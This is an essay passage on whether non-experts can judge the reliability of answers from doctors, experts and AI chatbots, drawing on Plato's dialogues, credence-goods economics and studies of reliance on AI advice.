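# Whether people can judge the reliability of answers they cannot evaluate

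## What it means to judge an answer you cannot evaluate

People often act on answers they do not know enough to assess. Patients follow doctors, litigants follow lawyers, and many people now ask chatbots the same medical and legal questions. Philosophers since Plato have treated this as a problem about knowledge and expertise. Economists know it from markets where sellers understand the product better than buyers do, and researchers who study how people work with AI call it the problem of appropriate reliance. In each case, the question is whether and how someone who does not know a subject can tell reliable advice from advice that only seems reliable.

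In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario and to decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most had a chatbot to help them. Two of these participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

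Suppose the second person had really been ill. Lying down in a dark room is sensible advice for many headaches. She would have needed some medical knowledge to see that it was wrong for this one, and with that knowledge she might not have asked.

She faces three questions that are easily confused: whether this answer is correct, how often the chatbot is right about symptoms like these, and how far she should rely on it tonight. Answering the second does not settle the first, because a reliable source sometimes errs and an unreliable one is sometimes right by luck. It does not settle the third either, because that also depends on the stakes. Let r be the share of such answers that are right, G what she gains by following a right answer, and L what she loses by following a wrong one, both compared with ignoring the advice. Following the advice is better on average than ignoring it only if r·G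 is greater than (1 − r)·L. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the loss must be less than nine times the gain. Here the gain is avoiding an evening in a hospital waiting room and the loss may be her life, so even a fairly reliable chatbot would not justify going to bed.

### The terms

A *novice* is a person who lacks the knowledge needed to assess an answer by its content. Whether someone is a novice depends on the question, so a heart surgeon can be a novice about roof repairs. An *expert* has many true beliefs about a field and can answer new questions in it correctly. Reputation doesn't make someone an expert, and an obscure technician may be one. The *source* is the person, text or AI system that gives the answer.

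*Reliability* is the share of a source's answers, on a stated kind of question, that are correct. The kind of question must be stated because the same source can be much more reliable on one kind than on another. When Bean and colleagues gave the full text of their ten scenarios directly to the three AI systems in the experiment, the systems named at least one relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%, so no single figure describes how reliable they are "on medicine". Reliability also depends on who asks. When participants typed the questions, the systems mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, in part because people left out symptoms. All three systems date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the written scenarios, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether ordinary users would benefit.

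*Reliance* is adopting or acting on a source's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, stresses that reliance is observable behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still rely on it because they have nothing better. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong answers and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones, and the same person can do both.

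Some experimenters define overreliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when a user starts with the correct decision, receives wrong advice from the AI system and switches. This definition is useful because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement between a person and a system may mean only that the person already thought the same. The broad definition is more useful for novices, who often have no first answer to give up.

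*Calibrated reliance* means relying on a source as much as its reliability on that kind of question warrants. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. A traveller who knows that a forecaster's predictions of rain come true eight times in ten, and packs accordingly, is well calibrated even if she has no idea which predictions will fail. Someone else may be fairly good at spotting weak answers and still follow far too many of them. Research on AI advice often treats discrimination as the standard. Raees and Papangelis, for example, use a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. That is much harder for novices than calibration, because by definition they cannot go by the content of the answer.

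### How often accepted answers are right

A short formula connects reliability with discrimination. Let r be the reliability of the source, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Of all the answers the source gives, a share r·a is right and accepted, and a share (1 − r)·b is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

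P(right | accepted) = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Suppose a source has r = 0.8 and a user has a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and the user accepts 72 of them; 20 are wrong and she accepts 8. Of the 80 answers she accepts, 72 are right, so her judgment raises the share of right answers from 0.8 to 0.9. But she also rejects 8 right answers along with 12 wrong ones.

If a = b, the two cancel and the formula gives r, whatever their common value. The accepted answers are then exactly as reliable as the source, whether the user accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin. A user's judgment adds nothing when a = b, even if she believes she is reading carefully.

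| The user's behaviour | r | a | b | P(right given accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some discrimination | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| No discrimination | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Prefers the wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Some discrimination, poor source | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Accepts almost nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The last row shows why the formula shouldn't be read as a score. The user in that row is nearly always right when she accepts an answer, but she rejects nine out of ten correct answers. Whether this is wise depends on what she does when she rejects an answer.

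The formula is even simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds for the source, r/(1 − r), multiplied by a/b. In the worked example that is 4 × 2.25 = 9, or nine to one. To get accepted answers that are 99% right from a source that is 80% right, the user would have to accept right answers about 25 times as readily as wrong ones. With a source that is 98% right, a ratio of 2.25 is enough. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, 34.0% of the conditions that the chatbots mentioned in conversation were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants put in their final answers. That corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 for these novices, though only roughly, since participants could also list conditions of their own.

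When r improves, b may rise too, because a better system may make fewer mistakes but also make them harder to notice. If r rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while b rises from 0.4 to 0.9, nine in ten of the answers accepted by the user in the worked example are still right. The system's improvement has only made up for the loss of her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the user finds out afterwards

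A user can estimate her own a and b only if she learns which answers were right, and how often she learns this depends on what she asked for. Economists similarly classify the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction Nelson had drawn in 1970. A buyer can judge *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase, but can judge *experience qualities*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities*, which remain hard to judge even after the purchase. A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

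Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. As Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the customer can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed everything the mechanic did. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that the term is also used for goods where the buyer knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it. Tuna is an example of this second kind. Its taste is an experience quality, which the buyer can judge by eating it, but eating it does not reveal whether the fishermen spared the dolphins.

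AI systems produce all three kinds of output. A rhyme for a birthday card is a search good, because the user can tell whether she likes it by reading it. A spreadsheet formula is an experience good for most people, because they try it on last month's figures and see whether the total agrees. A contract clause is a credence good, because if no dispute arises, the user will never know whether it would have held up in court. Medical advice can belong to different classes. Bad advice about a brain bleed can become obvious, though too late to help, while someone who takes a supplement for years on a chatbot's suggestion and stays well cannot tell whether it had any effect.

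People who cannot evaluate an expert's advice can be worse off for it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is what one would expect if sellers treat informed customers differently, but it does not prove that the extra operations were unnecessary, since doctors' families may differ in other ways. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds did little for efficiency, whereas requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality improved it a great deal.

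The economic theory typically assumes that the seller knows what the customer needs but may not be honest about it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that experts may also differ in their ability to make a diagnosis, but they set this aside as less specific to these markets. For AI, this is the larger part of the problem, because a chatbot may not have a correct diagnosis in the first place.

### How sounding right and being right come apart

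Most chatbots run on a *language model*, an AI system that developers first train to continue text. They feed it passages from an enormous body of writing, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage in a fitting style. It also picks up many facts, because true statements are often the most likely continuation. In later stages, developers train the model on sample answers and, often, on people's ratings of alternative answers, so that it produces more of what the raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. For many other questions, training promotes correctness indirectly,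 through what people have written and what raters approve of. Where little has been written on a subject, the model can still produce text in the right form, such as a reference with a plausible author and journal. A rater who cannot check an answer is also a novice, and may reward it for sounding right.

*Applications and Concerns of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models*, a review of studies on health care, reports that these models can present invented statements in excellent prose. Plato called a source that reproduces how a thing looks or sounds, without knowing whether it is good or true, an *imitator*, though people dispute whether the word fits language models. The evidence is also mixed on how well laypeople recognise bad answers. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers,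 while those in *But it sounded confident* often recognised inaccurate advice.

### Six answers

On the most pessimistic view, only people who know a subject can judge an answer in it, so a novice who picks good advice has mostly been lucky. Others hold that users can judge advice by its results, because they live with the consequences. Novices may also be able to judge the source instead of the answer, using *indirect signs* such as credentials or the agreement of others. If they cannot do that well enough, people with the necessary knowledge can test the system for them and publish how reliable it is. Defenders of questioning and proof argue that novices can judge the answer itself, because a person can sometimes check an argument that she could never have found. Lastly, developers might build the system to show how far to trust it, by attaching a probability to each answer that matches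 how often such answers turn out to be right.

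## Plato on the user, the maker and the imitator

All six answers take for granted that a source can sound right about a subject without knowing it. In the tenth and last book of the *Republic*, Plato explains how this can happen. The *Republic* is a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates, Plato's teacher, does most of the talking, in this book mainly with Plato's brother Glaucon. Their immediate subject is poetry. Socrates wants to keep most of it out of the ideal city because imitative poetry, he says, corrupts the minds of listeners who have no antidote, and the antidote is to know what imitation really is. (Numbers such as 601c are the standard page references for Plato's works.)

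### The painter's couch and the poet's medicine

Socrates holds that all couches share a single *Form*, which makes them couches. A carpenter has this Form in view when he builds a couch (596). Socrates then describes a craftsman who can make everything that other craftsmen make, as well as plants, animals, the earth and the sky. When Glaucon doubts that such a person could exist, Socrates tells him that Glaucon could do it himself by carrying a mirror around. He would immediately produce the sun and the furniture, but only their appearance, and a painter produces a couch in much the same way.

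Socrates distinguishes three couches: the Form, which he attributes to a god, the one a carpenter builds, and the one in a painting (597). The carpenter's couch looks different from the side and from the front, although it stays the same, and in Plato's account the painter copies only one of these looks (598). He can paint anything because he needs so little of each thing. He can paint a carpenter without knowing any carpentry, and if he is good and shows the picture from far enough away, he may deceive children and foolish people.

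A painted carpenter is an odd example, since few adults mistake a picture for a person, and Athenian theatregoers did not think they were watching real kings. Janaway (1995), in *Against Mimetic Poetry*, reads it as an analogy. People who admire a poet's generals and doctors believe that the poet must know about war and medicine, even though they don't believe that the characters exist. Socrates similarly concludes that if someone reports meeting a man who knows every craft better than anybody else, he has probably met an imitator and been fooled because he could not tell knowledge, ignorance and imitation apart.

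Socrates' example of an imitator is Homer, whose admirers argued that a good poet has to know what he writes about. Socrates gives two arguments against them (599–600). The first is that anyone who really understood war or government would rather practise it than describe it. The second is that there is no record of Homer practising either. Socrates agrees not to ask whether Homer cured anyone or only imitated doctors' talk, and asks instead which city was better governed because of him, as Sparta was because of Lycurgus, and which war went well on his advice. Janaway finds both arguments weak, because the first assumes that poetry is worth less than action and the second relies on a very small sample. But Plato does not need them, because a single good poem by someone ignorant of its subject would show that poets can write well without such knowledge, though not that they never have it.

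Socrates also says that if Homer had been able to make people better, he would have had devoted pupils, as Protagoras and Prodicus did. They were *sophists*, travelling teachers who charged for their lessons, and their pupils all but carried them on their shoulders. This is awkward evidence for Plato, because in another dialogue, the *Sophist*, he places sophists among the imitators who do not know. So by his own account, a teacher's popularity cannot show that he knows his subject, though a lack of pupils may count against him.

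Socrates says that poets persuade people through their language (601a–b). The poet uses words to lay on the colours of the various crafts. Listeners who know as little as he does, and who "judge only from his words" in Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, think that he speaks very well about cobbling or generalship. Much of the effect comes from metre, rhythm and melody. Without them, poems are like the faces of people who were young but never beautiful, once their youth has gone. This suggests testing advice by restating it in plain prose and seeing whether it still impresses. The test removes the influence of style, but it does little else for novices, who cannot judge plain advice about generalship either.

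### The flute-player, the flute-maker and the imitator

At 601c Socrates turns to a horse's reins and bit. A painter can paint them, and a cobbler and a smith can make them, but only the rider knows what they should be like. Socrates thinks the same is true of everything, so for each thing there is an art of using it, an art of making it and an art of imitating it.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that whether a tool, an animal or an action is good depends only on the use for which someone made it or for which it is naturally suited. The user has the most experience of how well it serves that use, so the user knows whether it is good and can tell the maker. A flute-player, for example, tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well and orders the kind she wants, and he does as she asks. He acquires a correct belief about which flutes are good because he spends time with someone who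 knows and has to listen to her. The imitator neither plays flutes nor takes orders from anyone who does, so he has neither knowledge nor correct belief about their quality (602a). He still imitates them, copying whatever looks fine to people who know nothing about flutes.

Socrates here denies for the first time that the imitator has even correct belief. As Janaway points out, an admirer could have granted that Homer lacked knowledge and still have found him useful because he happened to get things right. Socrates rules this out too quickly. He considers only two ways in which a painter might come to a correct opinion about bridles, by using them or by taking instructions from a rider, and a painter may well ride. Fendt, in *How to play the Platonic flute*, notes that the same person could be rider, leather-worker and draughtsman at different times. It follows that a painter can paint a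 convincing bridle without any correct belief about what makes a bridle good, but not that he has no such belief.

Moss (2007), in *What Is Imitative Poetry and Why Is It Bad?*, argues that a painter can seem expert without knowing about the things he paints because a thing's worth depends on how well it functions, which isn't visible. A lathe may look good to someone who has never used one because it is big, shiny or dramatically shaped. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about engines may know exactly what makes a car look fast to children. Moss adds that a painter who knew about lathes and painted a really good one that lacked these features would convince fewer people of his expertise.

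Knowledge can make it harder to impress novices. If bad lathes usually look better than good ones, a novice who chooses by looks will do worse than one who chooses at random. On Moss's reading, Plato comes close to this gloomy view, since he implies that being good and looking good rarely coincide.

The flute-maker is the person in the passage who most resembles someone taking advice. He may be unable to play, which would make him a novice about how flutes perform, but he gets correct beliefs by listening to the right person. Socrates does not explain how the maker finds that person. He says only that the maker has to listen, presumably because the player is his customer. A flute-maker whose customers played badly would also have to listen to them, and would end up with false beliefs.

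### Two claims that do not depend on each other

The passage combines two claims. The *imitation claim* is that someone who does not know what makes a thing good can still reproduce how it looks or sounds well enough to convince people who do not know the thing. The *use claim* is that people learn how good a thing is by using it.

Plato's claim that users learn through use which things are good could be true without his claim that ignorant people can imitate convincingly, and vice versa. Suppose a certain bit hurts the horse, and the pain makes it slow down in a way that feels to the rider like obedience. Riders would then prefer a bad bit, and only someone who examined the horse's mouth would know better. The claim about use would be false of bits, but painters could paint them as convincingly as before. Juggling is the opposite case. Nobody can convince even a child that he is keeping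 five balls in the air unless he really can. If everything were like that, there would be no ignorant imitators, but jugglers would still learn by juggling which balls handle well.

A novice therefore has to consider the passage's two claims separately. According to the imitation claim, a convincing answer may come from a source that does not know. The use claim offers some hope, because it gives her a way to find out whether the source knows. But she may have good reason to accept the first claim and no reason to think the second will help her.

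Elsewhere Plato makes each claim without the other. In the *Cratylus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates asks who can tell whether a carpenter has given a piece of wood the proper form of a shuttle, the tool that carries thread through a loom. His companion Hermogenes says that it is probably the weaver who will use the shuttle (390). In the same way, the lyre-player judges the lyre-maker's work and the navigator judges the shipbuilder's. Socrates uses these examples to discuss words. He imagines a lawgiver who makes names for things, and says that the judge of this work is the *dialectician*, a person who knows how to ask and answer questions. His argument is that users should judge and supervise the work of makers, and imitators play no part in it.

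The *Sophist*, which Fowler translated in 1921, contains the imitation claim without the use claim. The main speaker, a visitor, discusses people who use their own voice or body to resemble someone else. Some of them know what they imitate, as a man who mimics you must know you and what you look like, but others do not (267). He says that many people have only some sort of opinion about justice, not knowledge of it, and try hard to appear just in what they do and say. When he asks whether they all fail to seem just, his companion Theaetetus answers that quite the opposite is true.

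This corrects the impression Socrates gives in the *Republic* that imitators are always ignorant. It also makes it harder for the audience to judge a performer, because a convincing performance may come from someone who knows or from someone who does not. Sincerity does not show that a performer knows, because the people the visitor describes are imitating what they themselves take to be virtue and so need not be lying.

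A copy can look more convincing because it is inaccurate. Moss cites an earlier passage of the *Sophist* about very large statues. A viewer on the ground sees the upper parts from further away, so they would look too small if the sculptor kept the true proportions. Sculptors therefore replace these with proportions that look right from below.

### Is this the argument about couches again?

Scholars disagree about how the rider and the flute-player relate to the three couches. Both passages rank a maker second and an imitator last, so they can look like the same argument.

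| Example | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch (597) | A god, who makes the Form | A carpenter, who makes a couch | A painter |
| Reins and bit (601c) | A rider, who knows what they should be like | A cobbler and a smith | A painter |
| Flute (601d–602a) | A player, who knows which flutes are good | A flute-maker, who has correct belief | An imitator |

Janaway treats the passage on users and makers as a distinct argument. He worries, among other things, that the carpenter could earlier look to the Form of the couch, whereas makers now have only correct belief. Moss also notices that Socrates no longer mentions any Form, and thinks a maker who looked to a Form would be hard to reconcile with one who merely believes what the user tells him. But she sees more continuity, since on her reading Socrates first distinguishes a real couch from the appearance of one, and then what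 is really good from what appears good. She tentatively suggests that a Form may still be involved, either that of beauty or that of excellence.

Fendt objects that this merges two different examples, and he makes the same complaint about several other scholars, including Julia Annas and Seth Benardete. He counts three arguments. In the couch example, the truth belongs to a god, and humans can only copy it. In the example of the reins and bit, everyone involved is human, and the rider has learned what he knows through use. In the flute example, the person who knows is a musician and so, Fendt argues, an imitative artist. This puts an artist at the top of the scale, where the couch example had put artists at the bottom, even though the passage is an attack on artists.

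It seems right to separate the argument about couches, which concerns what a painter copies, from the later argument about who can tell whether a thing is good. A reader who does not believe in Forms can accept everything Socrates says about flutes. Fendt's division between the bridle and the flute is less convincing, because Plato introduces the flute-player as an example of what Socrates has just said about users in general.

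The apparent conflict over the maker may not be serious either, since a maker can try to give wood a certain form without knowing whether it has that form. In the *Cratylus*, a carpenter whose shuttle breaks makes another by looking to the form of a shuttle, not to the broken one. A page later, the weaver is the one who knows whether the carpenter has succeeded. Plato evidently saw no conflict between these two claims, at least in that dialogue.

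### What the flute-player knows

In the middle books of the *Republic*, knowledge in the strict sense requires a grasp of Forms, which only philosophers achieve. If flute-players had to know flutes in that sense, hardly any would qualify, and the use claim would not help ordinary people. McAleer, in *Are We There Yet?*, holds that Socrates uses "know" in its everyday sense here. The player knows what a good flute is, how it should sound and what makes it play well. The maker presumably knows how to make one, including how different woods behave and how long they need to dry, although Socrates does not mention this.

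Fendt also thinks that the user's knowledge is human and comes from working with things, perhaps by trial and error. Moss's suggestion about the Form of excellence would make it something grander. The wording favours Fendt's reading, since Plato says that the user knows most "by experience". But that reading also makes the contrast with the maker smaller. The two may believe exactly the same things about a given flute, and differ only in that the user has learned them by playing it while the maker relies on what the user told him.

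### Objections

One complaint is that a good copyist obviously knows something. McAleer criticises Socrates for ignoring the skill behind, for example, a painting that tricks the eye, and for comparing artists to people carrying a mirror around. *The Sophist's Puzzling Epistêmê in the Sophist* finds a more generous view in the *Sophist*, where the visitor concludes that the sophist lacks the truth but has a kind of knowledge that concerns opinion. Translators often render this as a mere semblance of knowledge, but the article rejects that translation because the Greek word concerns forming opinions.

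Plato can accept much of this. In the *Republic*, Socrates says the poet knows nothing except how to imitate, which concedes that he does know how to imitate. The imitator has to know what impresses people, and this is knowledge about the audience more than about flutes or wars. This reply gets weaker the more closely the audience can look. A painted carpenter seen from across a square needs only the right outline, but seen from a yard away he must hold the saw properly, and a painter who gets enough of these details right has learned some carpentry. A language model, unlike a painting, also has to answer new questions, so it is unclear whether it is an imitator in Plato's sense.

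A player can also know that a flute is bad without knowing why. She may hear that the low notes are flat and have no idea what in the flute causes it. Plato would probably answer that she doesn't need to know the cause, because her job is to report good and bad effects and the maker's job is to act on them. This is a fair answer about judging flutes. But Plato also has her tell the maker what kind of flute to produce, and for that she needs to know more than how a flute sounds, since she may ask for a change that spoils the high notes.

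Janaway suspects that most things have good and bad features that only a designer or producer could point out. His example is the computer, which someone may find excellent for her purposes while knowing very little about it. Paul Shorey, in a note to his translation of Plato, quotes Coleridge's remark that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Plato could reply that it is still the master who knows whether the horse is pleasant to ride. But going lame also makes a horse less useful to its rider, and the groom may notice that first.

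Most users are not skilled, and Janaway observes that many things, including the beds and tables of Socrates' earlier example, have no expert users at all. Socrates' wording suggests an answer. He speaks of an *art* of using things, and his users are riders, flute-players, weavers and navigators, who all had to learn something difficult. The *Cratylus* is clearer, since everybody uses words but the dialectician is the user who judges them. So Plato probably means that skilled users are authorities on the things they use, and he need not claim this of everyone who sleeps in a bed.

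A beginner who buys a flute is a user in the ordinary sense, but she cannot tell whether the squeaking comes from the flute or from her playing. If only skilled users can judge, she has to find one, and she may be no better at recognising a good flute-player than a good flute. Plato takes up this problem in the *Charmides* and the *Gorgias*. Aristotle also thought that users can judge, but he had more confidence in ordinary people.

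The hardest case for Plato is something like a diagnosis. A patient uses a diagnosis by acting on it, but she may still not learn from experience whether it was right, because many people recover under the wrong treatment and some die under the right one. Plato argues that knowledge follows necessarily from use, but this fails for credence goods such as a diagnosis. Even if their worth lies entirely in their use, the user may not be able to judge it. Plato might reply that the skilled user of a diagnosis is another doctor, such as a surgeon deciding where to cut. But then the person judging the diagnosis is again someone with medical knowledge rather than the patient.

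Plato does not reply to this directly, but the text contains material for a reply. When Socrates discusses poets and medicine, he raises the questions of whom a poet is reported to have cured and what pupils in medicine he left behind. Someone who is neither a doctor nor a patient could look into both. A little later, Socrates praises measuring, counting and weighing as remedies for misleading appearances, such as a stick looking bent in water (602c–d). He does not apply this to doctors. One could do so by counting how many of their patients recover, but a single patient with one illness and one diagnosis has too few cases to count.

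## The view that only someone who knows the subject can judge

In the *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that a patient cannot judge her doctor unless she is a doctor herself. If he is right, a lay patient who cannot judge a diagnosis by how she fares afterwards cannot judge it by assessing the doctor who made it either.

Plato's *Charmides* is about the virtue of temperance. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, defines it as a "science of science", knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. He and Socrates suppose at first that whoever had it could tell what he and other people know and don't know. Such a person would hand any job he did not understand to somebody who did, and a city run by people like him would make no mistakes (171d–172a). He could pick out good doctors without knowing any medicine, which is what a novice wants to do.

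Socrates objects that people know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the art of building. Someone who knew only about knowledge could perhaps tell that a man knows something, but not that he knows medicine (170).

### The argument about the doctor

Socrates then considers how anyone would test a doctor (171a–c). Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. To test whether someone is a doctor, one has to examine him on health and disease, because these are what medicine is about.
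2. This means asking whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right.
3. Only someone who knows medicine can answer either question.
4. Anyone who knows medicine is a doctor.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who is not one.

Socrates applies this view to people who wrongly believe they are doctors as well as to those who pretend, so getting good at spotting liars would not help a novice. He thinks the same holds for every craft.

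The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can check a doctor's words or actions without knowing medicine. Suppose a woman with bad headaches consults two men who both call themselves doctors. One blames her neck and tells her to rest, and the other blames pressure inside her skull and wants to operate. To decide between them, she would have to know what causes headaches like hers, and if she knew that, she would not have consulted them. She could ask someone else which of them is right, but his opinion is worth having only if he is a real doctor, and she can't test him any better than she could test the first two.

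A sceptic can use the same reasoning against other kinds of evidence. Lane's *Experts in Politics* (2024) lists four criteria by which Socrates recognises experts: testable arguments, consensus, credentials and a track record. She adapts the list from LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997) and adds that Socrates sometimes lets only other experts apply the criteria. Judging consensus, for example, can require expertise. If one doctor says that a patient's headaches come from the neck and another says that they come from tension, the patient may not know whether the doctors disagree or are describing the same condition.

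Plato may not accept the argument himself. Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, a chapter of a commentary on the dialogue, reads it as part of an attempt to reduce Critias's definition to absurdity. Socrates and Critias assume for this purpose that each ordinary science is knowledge only of its own subject matter. One odd result is that a doctor knows about health but nothing about medicine, because medicine is a science and sciences are the subject matter of temperance. But one can reject that assumption and still accept the five steps, which require only that medicine is about health and disease.

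### What kind of judgment the argument rules out

Tsouna allows that laypeople may judge a doctor's competence "merely on empirical grounds", but says that Socrates and Critias are talking about reliable judgments based on expertise. If only such judgments count, she finds it defensible, and possibly true, that no one but a doctor can tell a doctor from a charlatan.

The restriction makes the argument easier to defend but much less worrying. If "tell" means "tell as an expert would", the conclusion is close to a truism, since nobody can use expertise they don't have. A novice who wants to avoid quacks needs only to accept real doctors more often than quacks. To prove that she can't, Socrates would have to show that nothing a novice can observe is more common among doctors than among quacks. He doesn't argue for this claim, which is hard to believe.

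Anyone can check some of what a doctor says. If he says a fever will break by Thursday, the patient can see whether it does. One correct prediction proves little, because many fevers break without treatment, but a doctor whose predictions kept failing might lose his patients even if none of them knew medicine.

People can also learn things about a supposed doctor that have nothing to do with health. At the start of the dialogue, Critias passes Socrates off as a doctor to get the young Charmides to come over. Critias surely knew that this was false, because he had known Socrates for years and could see that he spent his days talking rather than treating the sick. Tsouna mentions that one could read the later argument as a joke at Critias's expense, because it implies that he could not have known whether what he said was true. His knowledge is a counterexample to the claim that one can test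 a doctor only by examining him on health and disease.

Knowledge of medicine also comes in degrees. Lane points to a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* (1282a) that distinguishes the ordinary practitioner, the master and the person with a general education in medicine. She takes Aristotle to imply that all of them can judge even the most expert doctor, much as a former gymnast can judge a competition between better gymnasts. On this view a nurse could judge a surgeon, but the view doesn't help someone with no medical education.

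Socrates' own practice is awkward for his argument, because he says that he is not an expert on virtue yet constantly questions people who claim to be. In the *Laches*, he tests what two generals know about courage and finds it inadequate. Tsouna asks how he can do this if testing someone's knowledge of a subject requires knowing it oneself. Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, argues that Socrates is an expert in recognising experts and that the dialogues contain a procedure for it. That would be close to the skill that Critias wanted and Socrates said he could not have. It may be enough to say that Socrates can expose a pretender by getting him to contradict himself, even if he cannot confirm that anybody is an expert.

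### The orator and the pastry-cook

A novice who could not tell a doctor from a pretender would choose between them at random. In the *Gorgias*, Plato considers whether she might do worse than chance by preferring the pretender.

Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, boasts that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor even about health. If the two competed in any city for the post of public doctor, he says, the orator would get it (456). As Sharples (1994) explains in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, Socrates points out that this is true only if the audience is ignorant (459b–c). This doesn't embarrass Gorgias, who thinks one of the attractions of rhetoric is that orators need no other expert knowledge.

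Gorgias sells lessons in rhetoric, so he has a reason to exaggerate its power, and his boast that orators can outtalk doctors is weak evidence. Even if the boast is true, it doesn't follow that ignorant audiences usually choose badly, because doctors can learn rhetoric or bring an orator along. Gorgias himself says that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and talked them into treatments they had refused. If doctors and quacks were equally persuasive on average, audiences who went by persuasiveness would do no better or worse than chance.

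A comparison later in the dialogue suggests why they might do worse. Socrates says that if he were ever on trial, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a pastry-cook before a jury of children (521e). Sharples explains that doctors and cooks both dealt with food, since diet was an important part of Greek medicine, but that in Plato's view cooks aimed only to please. The children remember the doctor for bitter drinks and painful operations, and the cook for sweets. They lack knowledge of health, and their strong preference for what is pleasant often misleads them. Adults can make the same mistake, for example by favoring a doctor who tells them they needn't stop smoking. This preference does the most harm when the right treatment hurts, though it does none when the pleasant advice happens to be right.

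### Blind trust

In articles of 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that novices should rely on experts even though they cannot judge them. A layperson doesn't have the expert's evidence and could not assess it if she did, so he thought her trust had to be blind, but that it could still be rational and could even give her knowledge. Scientists are often in the same position. In a large physics experiment, no single person can check everything the others have done, so if such trust could never give knowledge, the physicists would not know their own results.

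How well blind trust works depends on who is trusted. A patient who blindly trusts an excellent doctor will do very well, and probably better than if she followed only the advice she liked, but one who trusts a quack cannot tell him from a good doctor. Hardwig explains how a patient can benefit from a good doctor once she has one, but not how she could find one except by luck. The philosopher Alvin Goldman later replied that trust need not be wholly blind, because a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have evidence about the expert.

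### Fields with a test that outsiders can see

How much a novice can find out depends on the field. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if an ordinary adult can recognise when its results are successful. Axe-throwing is obvious, because you can hand a supposed expert an axe and point to a target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious too. Outsiders can barely understand what an engineer says, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession as a whole and therefore its licences. They can then trust an engineer they know is licensed without understanding any of her work.

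In a *subtle* field, it takes expertise to tell good results from bad ones. Nguyen thinks particle physics is probably subtle, but outsiders can still check it through what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls "indirect calibration". Nuclear engineers depend on the work of particle physicists, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs or a bomb explodes. A working reactor is therefore some evidence that the physicists know what they are doing, though it is weaker evidence for a theory that no engineer has used.

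Nguyen's *cognitive islands* are fields that are subtle and also isolated, in that no obvious field depends on them. He suggests that art and morality may be islands. A newcomer to free jazz cannot tell which of two saxophonists is brilliant and which is just making noise. She could ask a critic, but she would have to decide which critics have good taste. She also cannot check the critics indirectly, because nobody builds anything that would break if the critics were wrong.

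Nguyen doesn't claim to prove that any particular field is an island, and his examples show how hard fields are to classify. He mentions macroeconomics as a possible case, but elsewhere includes economics among the fields that outsiders can test to some extent. He also allows for near-islands, which he calls cognitive swamps, and thinks high finance may have been one before the mortgage crash.

Several philosophers, including LaBarge on Nguyen's reading, have argued for similar reasons that moral experts are hard to find. Michael Cholbi went further, concluding that moral experts are useless because people who can recognise them don't need their advice and people who need it can't recognise them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between these two groups. He imagines a friend, Samantha, who almost always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but in moments rather than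 a month. If he has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, he has good reason to follow her advice. He can even recognise someone as better than himself, such as an academic adviser whose new arguments regularly change his mind. But he concedes that a complete novice on a cognitive island cannot identify the experts there, which is much the same conclusion that Socrates reached about doctors.

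### How a beginner can get worse

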